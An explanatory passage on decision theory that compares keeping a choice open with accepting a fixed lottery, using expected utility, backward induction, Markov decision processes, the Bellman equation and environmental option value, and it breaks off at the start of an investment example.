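# Keeping Options Open or Accepting a Lottery in Sequential Decisions

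## Decision trees, Markov decision processes and lotteries

In a sequential decision problem, an agent (usually a person, sometimes a firm or a computer program) makes choices in stages, often with chance events in between. Someone planning a holiday might buy a voucher and pick the destination next month, or enter a prize draw and go to whichever destination they win. The possible destinations are the same, but the traveller chooses one with the voucher, whereas the prize draw selects one at random. Economists, philosophers and researchers on automated planning try to quantify that difference, mostly using the same few concepts: the lottery, expected utility, the decision tree and the Markov decision process.

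### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a gamble that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 300 with probability 0.3 and 200 with probability 0.2. On average it pays 50 + 90 + 40 = 180 dollars. That average settles the matter only for an agent who cares about money in strict proportion to its amount, and most people don't. So decision theorists give each outcome $x$ a utility $u(x)$, a number for how much the agent values it, and average the utilities instead. The expected utility of a lottery $L$ with outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

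$$EU(L) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, u(x_i).$$

Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher $EU$.

Calculating expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes. A coin flip between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, the 5 could be replaced with a 10, which would give the second flip the higher average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which uses this example, describes how to solve the problem by measuring utility with lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took up. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method finds the chance of Cardiff at which the agent is indifferent between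 a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperature, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

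Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, so no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse any risk of it, however small. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

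Of the axioms, independence has the most famous counterexample, which comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Two lotteries each depend on a draw from the same hundred numbered tickets. The first pays 2,400 dollars whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people prefer the first. If tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing in both lotteries, many of the same people switch, and prefer the 33 per cent chance of 2,500 dollars to the 34 per cent chance of 2,400 dollars. Independence forbids the switch because the change was identical in both lotteries, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money can reproduce both preferences. People who switch often don't seem irrational, and some decision theorists have built rival theories to accommodate them. The axiom still matters in what follows because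 it lets an agent evaluate one branch of a problem without looking at the others.

### Solving a small tree backwards

A decision tree lays out choices and chance events in the order they happen. The agent selects the branch at a choice node, while the environment determines it at a chance node, with given probabilities. Each path ends in an outcome with its utility. Health economists, who use such trees to compare treatments, often call chance nodes "probability nodes", as in YHEC's *Decision tree* (2016).

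Deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk gives about the smallest tree that has both a choice node and a chance node. The choice node has two branches. Taking the umbrella leads directly to a comfortable but encumbered walk (utility 6). Leaving it leads to a chance node, where it stays dry with probability 0.7 and rains with probability 0.3. The walk is delightful if it stays dry (utility 10) and miserable if it rains (utility 0).

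Backward induction solves the tree from its far end:

1. Replace the chance node with the average of what follows it: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.
2. At the choice node, compare the branches, 6 and 7, and keep the larger.

The walker leaves the umbrella at home, and the whole problem is worth 7, although no actual walk has utility 7. If the chance of rain were 0.5, the chance node would be worth 5 and taking the umbrella would be better. The two branches are worth the same when the chance of rain is 0.4.

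The same two steps solve a tree of any finite size. *How fast can a parent estimate the value of their children?* (2026), a paper on quantum algorithms for games, writes the rule as a recursion. An end point's value is its number, a choice node's value is the maximum of its children's values, and a chance node's value is the mean of its children's values. The paper also allows nodes where an opponent picks the child that is worst for the agent, so the value is the minimum.

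It is partly up to the modeller whether to treat the environment as a lottery or as an opponent. Randour (2016), in *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity*, gives the example of commuting. A commuter deciding whether to buy a car or a yearly train pass cares about average travel time, so traffic and delays are best modelled as chance. On the morning of a very important meeting, the same commuter may prefer the route that guarantees arriving on time, even if it is slower on average, and then it makes sense to plan as though the traffic were an opponent. Expected utility treats the environment as a lottery, so it requires probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took these as given, whereas Leonard Savage's later theory derives them, along with the utilities, from the agent's own preferences.

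Backward induction also assumes that the agent can predict its own choices, because the value of a later choice node depends on what the agent will do there. Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens untied and then sail home, but he foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay. He therefore rules out that plan and has the crew tie him to the mast. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, whereas a naive planner sets off on the best-looking path without asking whether they will stick to it. When preferences stay fixed and satisfy the axioms above, the two approaches agree, and an agent can value a later choice node at the value of its best branch. Peter Hammond argued in the 1970s and 1980s that only expected utility maximisers can rely on this in every tree. Defenders of other theories have disputed his argument, some by rejecting sophisticated choice.

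### From trees to Markov decision processes

Trees get big quickly. With two actions at each choice node and two possible results of each action, every round multiplies the number of paths by four, and ten rounds give more than a million. Much of that is duplication, since many paths lead to situations that are alike in everything that matters from then on. A Markov decision process, or MDP, merges them. It consists of

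- a set of states $s$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $a$ available to it;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- rewards $R(s, a, s')$, a number for each such step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, normally at least 0 and below 1, which multiplies the worth of a reward for each step of delay.

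"Markov" means that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, however the agent got there. The description of the state must therefore include everything relevant. If the agent cannot observe something that matters, its beliefs can serve as the state instead. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which an object is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor identifies the correct room 85 per cent of the time. One reading of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85 and a second raises it to about 0.97, and the agent needs to remember only that probability.

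An MDP keeps everything in the tree picture because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, it can be unrolled into a tree in which the agent's nodes and chance nodes alternate. In this literature, the agent is whatever selects the actions, and Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an MDP small enough to check by hand. A machine is either good or worn, and in each period its owner keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good machine earns 1 and leaves it worn with probability one half. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing costs 0.5 and guarantees a good machine next period. The discount factor is 0.9.

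A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. It can name one definite action or give a probability for each action, which adds the agent's own randomness to the environment's. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the agent never needs to randomize, since some deterministic policy is always optimal. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onward. Under the policy "never replace", a worn machine earns 0.2 at every step, so its value is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, and a good machine has a value of about 3.45. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the value of the state under the best policy. Here the best policy is to keep a good machine and replace a worn one, which raises the value of a worn machine to about 4.31 and that of a good machine to about 5.34.

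### The Bellman equation

Comparing every policy in turn would be hopeless in a large problem. Richard Bellman, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, showed that problems of this type reduce to a recursive backward induction, and called the method dynamic programming. The resulting equation is easiest to read in two lines, the form that *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026), a paper on planning algorithms, uses:

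$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} Q^*(s,a)$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

The second line is the chance node. For a given action, it averages over the next states, weighting each by its probability. The result, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The first line is the choice node, where the agent picks the action with the highest value. The umbrella tree uses the same two operations, but here $V^*$ appears on both sides, because an MDP can return to the same state and may have no end from which to work backwards.

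The machine's numbers satisfy the equation. In the worn state, keeping yields 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, or about 4.08, and replacing yields −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34, or about 4.31. The maximum, 4.31, equals the value of the worn state.

A planner can find such numbers by starting from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the one solution. Rawat's example takes 59 passes to come within 0.01 of the solution when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 847 when it is 0.99, but the best policy appears after the second pass.

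The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to whole histories, give each history a utility, but they don't require that utility to be a sum of rewards from the separate steps. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) identifies the additional assumption needed for the case without discounting. Swapping one past for another that ends in the same state must change the utility of every possible continuation by the same amount, so that the past never affects how the agent ranks its prospects. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves a related result with discounting, in which the discount factor may vary from step to step. An agent who would enjoy a prize less after narrowly missing a better one violates these conditions, unless the modeller includes the near miss in the state.

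### Three prizes, offered in two ways

An example with three prizes is enough to compare keeping a choice open with accepting a lottery. The prizes a, b and c have utilities 9, 3 and 0. Because utilities are measured by preferences over lotteries, b's utility of 3 means that the agent is indifferent between getting b for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of a and a two-thirds chance of c.

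Suppose the agent has a menu of these three prizes and will pick whichever one it wants tomorrow. Each prize is then a retained option, an outcome the agent can still select later. Suppose instead that the agent has accepted a fixed lottery, a machine that will deliver one of the three prizes tomorrow, each with probability 1/3. The lottery is fixed because nothing the agent does in the meantime can change those odds.

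In an MDP, the menu is a state with three actions, each of which leads with certainty to a different prize. The machine is a state with a single action, "wait", which leads to each prize with probability 1/3. Reaching a prize gives a reward equal to its utility and ends the process, so the prize states have no further value. Prizes arrive after the same delay in both cases, so discounting would scale both values by the same factor, and we can set $\gamma$ to 1. The same three prizes are one step away from either state, but the Bellman equation values the menu at 9, the maximum of their utilities, and the machine at 4, the mean.

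Neighbouring fields use the word "option" in different ways. In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at an agreed price. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science where programs learn policies from experience, an option is a course of action that lasts several steps and has its own rule for when to stop. Philosophers often use the word for anything an agent might choose, including lotteries; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "option" and "prospect" as equivalent. The term "retained option" is narrower than this. The machine's prizes are all possible outcomes, but none of them is a retained option once the agent has accepted the machine.

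## When a retained choice beats a fixed lottery

The menu is worth 9 and the machine is worth 4. Other prizes and odds would change the size of this gap but not its direction. A choice among prizes is worth at least as much as a lottery over the same prizes, provided four conditions hold. When one of the conditions fails, the lottery can be worth more, and we can usually work out exactly when.

### A maximum is never below an average

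Let $M$ be the highest utility on the menu. If every prize $x_i$ in the lottery is also on the menu, none of them has a utility above $M$, so

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\,M = M.$$

Subtracting one side from the other gives the size of the menu's advantage:

$$M - EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,\bigl(M - u(x_i)\bigr).$$

This is the average shortfall from the best prize. The machine's shortfalls are 0, 6 and 9, each with probability 1/3, so the average is 5. If a machine delivered a with probability 0.9, and b and c with probability 0.05 each, the average shortfall would be only 0.75.

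The advantage disappears only if every prize the lottery might deliver ties for best on the menu. This happens if the machine is certain to deliver a, or if the agent likes all the possible prizes equally and the menu holds nothing better. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a paper on what a superintelligent machine with unknown desires would choose, describes an agent that can bring about any outcome for certain, or can take an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. Whatever the agent desires, the uncertain act is never better than every certain one, and it ties for best only if the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes. It can still be better than some of the certain acts, just as the prize machine, worth 4, is better than a sure b, worth 3.

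Delaying the choice adds nothing to the menu's advantage here. A menu with only a on it is also worth 9, so an agent who knows what it likes could take a today and lose nothing. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with someone who chooses a restaurant menu months before the dinner. If she knows what she will want to eat, a menu is worth exactly as much as its best dish, so she never strictly prefers a menu of two dishes to a menu with only the better one. Postponing the choice helps only if she might learn something about the world or her own tastes in the meantime.

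Flexibility also doesn't need a separate bonus on top of the 9. Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, define the "brittleness" of an action as its average shortfall from the action that would have been best given what happened. They prove that the least brittle action is always the one with the highest expected utility, so anyone who maximises expected utility already gets this kind of flexibility.

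### Imitating the lottery

The same conclusion follows without any arithmetic. An agent with the menu can roll a die and choose option a on a 1 or 2, option b on a 3 or 4, and option c on a 5 or 6. This gives the same odds as the machine, and a suitable random device could produce any other odds. So the menu is at least as good as the machine. The machine can't reproduce the menu, because its owner has no way to guarantee getting option a.

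The lotteries over three prizes form a triangle whose corners are the sure prizes. The menu gives access to every point in the triangle, while the machine gives access only to the centre. Expected utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line across the triangle, so it is always highest at a corner, and an expected utility maximiser never needs the die.

The imitation argument assumes less about the agent than the averaging argument does, because people who switch between Allais's lotteries have no fixed utilities to average but can still roll a die. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) models agents who may prefer a mixture to its ingredients, and who randomise on purpose to get their favourite mixture from a menu. Such an agent can value a menu more than any single item on it. Dekel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent is indifferent to an extra option of randomising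 over the menu, which they consider a weak requirement.

The menu's advantage doesn't depend on risk aversion either. Shachter and Mandelbaum (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, draw a tree in which someone can commit to one of two plans, choose between them now, or choose between them later. Choosing now is at least as good as either commitment, and choosing later is at least as good as choosing now "if there is no cost to waiting". They show that this holds however risk-averse the decision maker is. They define a decision as an irrevocable commitment, so someone who can change their mind for free has not decided yet. By that definition, a traveller who can hand back the prize-draw ticket for free and pick a destination instead still has a menu.

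### What the argument assumes

Both versions of the argument rely on the same four premises:

1. Every prize in the lottery is also on the menu.
2. Only outcomes matter, not how they came about.
3. Keeping the choice is free, and the chosen prize arrives as soon as the lottery's would.
4. The later self will choose by the agent's present preferences.

If all four premises are true, the lottery cannot be better than the retained choice. If any premise fails, whether the agent should take the lottery depends on how badly it fails.

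### A prize missing from the menu

Suppose the shop has run out of a, so the menu contains only b and c, with utilities 3 and 0. The alternative is a lottery that gives a with probability $p$ and c otherwise. Its expected utility is $9p$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is above 1/3. At even odds the lottery is worth 4.5, so the agent should take it. Randomizing between b and c wouldn't help an agent who kept the menu, because no mix of the two gives any chance of a.

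The threshold of 1/3 is the same chance that gave b its utility of 3 in the first place. More generally, if the best item on the menu has utility $m$, and the lottery pays either a high prize $h$ or a low prize $l$, with $m$ between the two, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{m-l}{h-l}.$$

If the consolation prize were b instead of c, the break-even probability would be zero, so any chance of winning a would make the lottery better than the menu.

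A missing prize lowers a menu's value only if the agent prefers it to everything that is left. If b and c are removed but a remains, the menu is still worth 9. The length of a menu is therefore a poor guide to its value. A menu of a hundred prizes, none with a utility above 3, is worth less than a 40 per cent chance of a.

### Caring about how the prize arrives

Some people would enjoy a present more if they hadn't picked it themselves. If surprise adds $s$ to the utility of whatever arrives, the machine is worth $4+s$ and beats the menu when $s$ is above 5, the original gap. Gallow describes an agent who prefers not to know what the future brings and may therefore choose the uncertain act over every certain one. The timing of news can also matter in itself. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, give axioms for agents who distinguish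 between lotteries by when the uncertainty resolves, and show that no single utility function over the payoffs can represent such preferences.

A modeller can account for the surprise by treating "a as a surprise" and "a by my own choice" as different outcomes. Expected utility then works as before, but the machine now offers prizes that are not on the menu, so this becomes a case of a missing prize.

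### The largest fee worth paying

Suppose that keeping the menu costs a fee $k$, measured in utility, and accepting the machine costs nothing. The menu is still at least as good as long as $M - k \ge EU(L)$, so the largest fee worth paying is

$$k^* = M - EU(L),$$

which is 5 for the three prizes. That is the average shortfall again. An agent should pay up to that amount to avoid the lottery, and not more.

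A fee in money requires one more step, because attitudes to risk come in. Let the prizes be 900 dollars, 300 dollars and nothing. An agent who cares only about the average would pay up to 900 − 400 = 500 dollars to choose instead of drawing. For an agent whose aversion to risk doesn't vary with wealth, Shachter and Mandelbaum measure a lottery by its certain equivalent, the sure sum that is exactly as good:

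$$CE = -\frac{1}{r}\,\ln E\bigl[e^{-rX}\bigr].$$

Here $X$ is the uncertain amount of money and $r$ is the degree of risk aversion. The break-even fee is the difference between the two certain equivalents. With $X$ in hundreds of dollars and $r = 0.5$, the agent would accept a sure 44 dollars in place of a coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing. It values the machine at about 178 dollars and would pay up to 722 dollars to keep the choice. An agent with $r = -0.5$ enjoys risk and values the machine at about 692 dollars, but would still pay up to 208 dollars to keep the choice.

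Keeping a choice can have drawbacks other than a payment. Gallow points out that an ability that comes with no burden never makes an agent worse off, but a larger menu takes more deliberation and may cause resentment in people who have fewer options. In *The Price of Flexibility*, Ortoleva (2008) subtracts the effort of thinking from the value of the menu, and this effort is zero when there is only one item. If choosing from the three prizes takes more than 5 units of effort, the agent does better with the machine.

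### The longest delay worth accepting

Now let the machine deliver today, while the menu opens only after $n$ steps. With discount factor $\gamma$, the menu is worth $\gamma^n M$ today. As long as both values are positive, waiting pays when

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \left(\frac{EU(L)}{M}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Waiting one step for the menu is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 4/9 (about 0.44), while waiting ten steps requires about 0.92. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent should wait up to seven steps but not eight, because the menu's present value falls from 4.30 to 3.87, below the lottery's value of 4. If there is also an upfront fee, the agent should pay at most $\gamma^n M - EU(L)$, which is 4.1 for a single step at $\gamma = 0.9$.

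This calculation requires a utility scale on which zero stands for what the agent gets while it waits, which in this example is nothing. Adding 10 to every utility would leave the preferences between lotteries unchanged, but would raise the one-step threshold from 4/9 to 14/19, or about 0.74. If every prize were worse than nothing, delay would make the menu more attractive rather than less.

### Do people pay too much?

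Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested whether people pay more than the break-even fee to keep an option. They gave 157 people a computer game with 100 clicks and three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside any room paid 3 cents on average, and moving to another room used up a click without paying anything. For some players, a room disappeared permanently if they didn't visit it for 15 clicks. These players changed rooms 16.7 times on average and lost 14 per cent of the profit they could have made by staying in one room. Players whose rooms all stayed open changed 7.5 times and lost 8 per cent.

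All three rooms paid the same on average, so a player who knew this and cared only about average earnings should have paid nothing to keep a second room open. But the players had to explore to find out, and Shin and Ariely accept that this result alone doesn't show a mistake. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence of one, because telling some players in advance that the averages were identical did not significantly reduce the effect of the threat.

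Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, defend the players. They ran a similar game with 63 students, in which the rooms gave 50, 55 and 60 points on average, so exploring could raise a player's score. Moving from the worst room to the best used one click, but it raised the expected total if more than six clicks remained. In a casino said to have steady payouts, the threat of closure raised the number of moves from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was largest in a casino where the machines were rumoured to give less the longer they were played.

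Neth and colleagues conclude that keeping options open can be a sensible adaptation to environments where the current option wears out. The arithmetic supports this, since an alternative is worth a larger fee if the current option may soon be worse. But this reasoning doesn't readily explain the fees paid by players who knew that the rooms had the same payoffs, so those players probably still overpaid to some extent.

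### A later self with different tastes

The menu is worth 9 only if the person who chooses tomorrow still wants a. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, start from a model by the economist Robert Strotz, in which the present self has utility $u$ and the later self chooses by another utility, $v$. The present self values the menu at

$$V = \max\{\,u(x) : x \text{ is one of the later self's favourites}\,\},$$

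where the maximum only breaks ties. If tomorrow's favourite is b, the menu is worth 3 today, and if it is c, the menu is worth 0. The machine, at 4, is better in both cases. If the later self will want a with probability $q$ and c otherwise, the menu is worth $9q$, and the machine wins when $q$ is below 4/9.

To the present self, a choice by an unpredictable later self is one more lottery. Dekel and Lipman note that the same mathematics applies when "Nature" or another person will choose from the set of outcomes. The present self also can't count on imitating a lottery by rolling a die later, because a later self with other tastes may ignore the result. An agent who foresees this change in tastes and can take option a today should do so, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

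### Lotteries whose prizes are menus

Many real offers are neither a pure menu nor a pure lottery. An applicant to several universities, for instance, waits to see which ones make an offer and then picks one of those. Chance selects the menu and the agent selects from it. If menu $F_j$ turns up with probability $q_j$, the value of the whole arrangement is an average of maxima:

$$\sum_j q_j \max_{x \in F_j} u(x).$$

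Suppose a coin flip decides which two of three prizes, a, b and c, an agent can choose between. Heads offers a or c, and tails offers b or c. Backward induction assigns a value of 9 to the choice node after heads and 3 to the one after tails, so the chance node has their average value, 6.

The agent could also settle everything before the toss. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, treat a whole sequence of decisions as one choice of an "action tree", another name for a policy. Here there are four to choose from:

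| Choice after heads | Choice after tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 6 |
| a | c | 4.5 |
| c | b | 1.5 |
| c | c | 0 |

Each row is a fixed lottery, so flipping the coin and then choosing is equivalent to choosing from a menu of four lotteries, and is worth as much as the best of them. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) defines the mixture of two menus this way, as the set of all mixtures of one item from each menu, and interprets it as a lottery over which menu the agent faces.

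By the imitation argument, such mixed cases are worth no more than a pure choice and no less than a pure lottery. An agent with the full menu of a, b and c could toss a coin and restrict itself to the menu that came up, so the full menu, which is worth 9, must be worth at least the coin's 6. An agent facing the coin could pick at random from whichever menu came up, so the coin must be worth at least as much as a machine that did this on the agent's behalf. That machine would be worth only 3, half of 4.5 plus half of 1.5.

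A guaranteed menu doesn't always beat an uncertain one. The coin is worth 6, while a guaranteed choice between b and c is worth 3, because only the coin can lead to a. The option that leaves more choices ahead isn't always better either. Gallow describes a game in which an agent either takes a safe option, which ends the game, or plays a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, chooses again. Playing leaves more choices ahead than the safe option does. If the safe option is worth 3, survival leads to a menu worth 9, and death counts as 0, a round is worth 7.5. If death counts as −50 instead, a round is worth about −0.8 and the safe option is better.

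If thinking takes no effort, it makes no difference whether the agent plans before the toss or chooses after it. In Ortoleva's model the timing can matter, because the lottery takes place only after the agent has chosen from every menu it might face. Suppose each menu takes 1 unit of effort to think through. Planning for both menus leaves 6 − 2 = 4, whereas waiting for the toss and thinking about only one leaves 6 − 1 = 5.

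In an experiment by Salgado, which Ortoleva describes, people could choose from a menu of 50 gambles or exchange it for a lottery over smaller menus, in which a computer kept 5 of the 50 at random. They had to decide without knowing which 5 it would keep. Since all 5 were already on the original menu, an agent who found thinking effortless would never gain by accepting. Even so, 48 per cent accepted, compared with 32 per cent when the original menu had 25 gambles. If the 50 gambles were worth 1 to 50 points, the best of a random 5 would average 42.5, a loss of 15 per cent. With 25 gambles worth 1 to 25 points, the loss would be about 13 per cent. More people therefore accepted with the larger menu even though they gave up slightly more, presumably because accepting spared them more work.

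## Waiting for information before an irreversible choice

An agent might gain by postponing a choice if it expects useful information, but not if it already knows which prize it wants. Suppose action A yields 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, action B does the reverse, and the two states are equally likely. If the agent must choose before learning the state, either action is a lottery with an expected value of 5. If it learns the state first, it can always choose the action that yields 10.

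The two cases differ only in the order of the nodes, not in the actions, payoffs or probabilities. When the choice comes first, backward induction averages each action's payoffs over the states and takes the larger average. When chance comes first, it takes the larger payoff in each state and then averages. The value of waiting is the difference between the two results, here 10 − 5 = 5.

If the news takes one step to arrive, choosing later is worth 10γ today, so waiting is better than choosing now when γ exceeds 1/2. Waiting can also be better when the news is imperfect. With a signal that identifies the right state 85 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 8.5γ, which is more than the 5 available now when γ exceeds about 0.59. With a signal that is right only half the time, waiting is worth 5γ, which is less than choosing now. A planner that wrongly assumes the news will arrive can therefore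 do worse by waiting for it.

### Why the later choice is worth at least as much

Write $u(a,s)$ for the utility of action $a$ in state $s$. In any given state, the best action for that state does at least as well as any particular action $b$:

$$\max_a u(a,s) \;\ge\; u(b,s).$$

Averaging both sides over the states preserves the inequality. Since it then holds for every $b$, it holds for the action with the highest expected utility, which gives

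$$E\bigl[\max_a u(a,s)\bigr] \;\ge\; \max_a E\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr].$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the news and the right side is the value of choosing before it. If $a^*$ is the best action to take before the news, the gap is

$$E\bigl[\max_a u(a,s) - u(a^*,s)\bigr],$$

which is what Chávez and Shachter call the brittleness of $a^*$. It is zero only if $a^*$ is a best action in every state that might occur, so news that could never change the decision is worth nothing, however surprising it is.

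The proof holds whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose A and B pay in dollars. An agent whose utility is the square root of the payoff dislikes risk, and values the uninformed choice as much as a certain $2.50. An agent whose utility is the square of the payoff likes risk, and values the same choice at about $7.07. Both prefer the informed choice, which is worth $10 to each. The proof also covers an agent that is unsure what it will want later, if the states represent its possible future tastes.

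Economists also use "option value" to mean something that does depend on risk aversion. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traces this usage to Burton Weisbrod, who in 1964 described the extra value people place on keeping a good available when they are unsure whether they will want it. This extra value is closer to an insurance premium than to the value of waiting.

Better information is never worth less, provided it is free and the agent can ignore it. Graham-Tomasi cites David Blackwell's 1951 result that if adding noise to one signal produces another, the original signal is at least as valuable in every decision. An agent with the original signal could add the noise itself and so do anything that an agent with the noisier signal could do, much as in the argument about imitating a lottery with a die.

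### Developing a valley

Choosing early sacrifices the value of waiting only if the choice is hard to undo. Environmental economists took up irreversible choices in 1974, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and in work by Claude Henry. The standard example is a tract of wild land that its owner can develop later but can't restore once developed.

Suppose the owner of a valley plans for two periods, without discounting. Developing it now earns 1 in the first period, while preserving it earns nothing. In the second period, a developed valley is worth 6. A preserved valley is worth 10 if researchers find a useful plant there and 0 if they don't, with equal chances. There are three plans to compare:

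- Developing now is worth 1 + 6 = 7.
- Preserving now and deciding later without any news is worth 6. The preserved valley would be worth only 5 on average, so the owner would develop it in the second period.
- Preserving now and deciding after the researchers report is worth 8. The owner keeps the valley if they find the plant and develops it otherwise, for an average of 10 and 6.

If the owner ignores the research, preserving the valley is worth 6, so the owner develops at once for 7. Taking the research into account raises the value of preserving to 8, so the owner preserves the valley. The quasi-option value (Arrow and Fisher's term) is the gain from learning if the owner preserves the valley now, 8 − 6 = 2. It also equals the one-half chance that developing will prove a mistake times the size of that mistake, 10 − 6 = 4.

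In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) use a model where the owner develops either everything or nothing, and prove that the prospect of new information never strengthens the case for developing now. Immediate development leaves nothing to decide later, so the prospect of information can't change its value, but it can raise the value of preservation. They assume that the information doesn't depend on developing the land, which is reasonable if it comes from studying the species there.

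Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the idea with a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Mexico, which breeders might use to create a crop that regrows every year. They assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving its habitat brings any benefit. The expected future benefits are 3.11 billion dollars from development and 0.76 billion from preservation. The quasi-option value is still 328 million dollars, so development now is worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. The example is partly hypothetical and the quasi-option value depends on the assumed probabilities, but it shows that preserving land can be right even when the expected future benefits of development are about four times as large.

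### Where the definitions disagree

W. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information, a similar quantity that some economists have treated as the same. The value of information is the value of the best plan with news minus the value of the best plan without it. For the valley, that is 8 − 7 = 1, since an owner who expected no news would develop now. Quasi-option value is the value of information conditional on not developing yet. For the valley it is 2, because it compares two plans that both start with preservation.

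Investment theorists use a third measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They start from the best plan for someone who can wait and learn, and subtract the best plan for someone who must act now or never. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, works out how this relates to quasi-option value. In the valley, never developing is worth 5 and developing now is worth 7, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 8 − 7 = 1. Changing the first-period profit from development separates the three measures:

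| First-period profit from developing | Best first step | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | preserve | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | preserve | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | develop | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At a profit of 3, the owner should develop now, so the prospect of news is worth nothing. The quasi-option value is still 2, because it measures what the news would be worth to an owner who preserved the valley anyway. At a profit of −1, the Dixit–Pindyck value is the largest of the three because it includes what Traeger calls the simple option value, the benefit of being able to develop later even without news. That benefit is 1, since developing in the second period is worth 6 and never developing is worth 5.

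Both approaches lead to the right decision if the owner applies them correctly. Under the Dixit–Pindyck approach, the owner waits if the option value is positive, and otherwise develops if doing so now is better than never doing so. Under the other approach, the owner develops now only if the advantage of developing now over never developing exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. If the first-period profit is 1.5, for example, developing now beats never developing by 2.5, and the quasi-option value is 2. An owner who left out the simple option value would therefore develop now, even though developing now is worth 7.5 and waiting is worth 8.

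In 1975, John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher proposed another definition of quasi-option value, as the charge on early development that would lead an owner who ignores future news to the right decision. In the valley, such an owner develops whenever the first-period profit is above 0, while an owner who anticipates the news develops only when that profit is above 2, so the right charge is 2. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, calls this charge a "quasi-option tax" to distinguish it from quasi-option value. The two are easy to confuse because they are equal when the owner must develop all of the valley or none of it. If the owner can develop part of it, the tax applies to each additional acre, whereas the quasi-option value is a total. The disagreement over which quantity to call quasi-option value doesn't change the decisions about the valley.

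### Investment as an option

Building a factory can be as irreversible for a firm as developing a valley, since a steel plant is of little use except for making steel. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a factory that costs 800 dollars and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 100 dollars now. Next year the price will move to either 150 or 50 dollars, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

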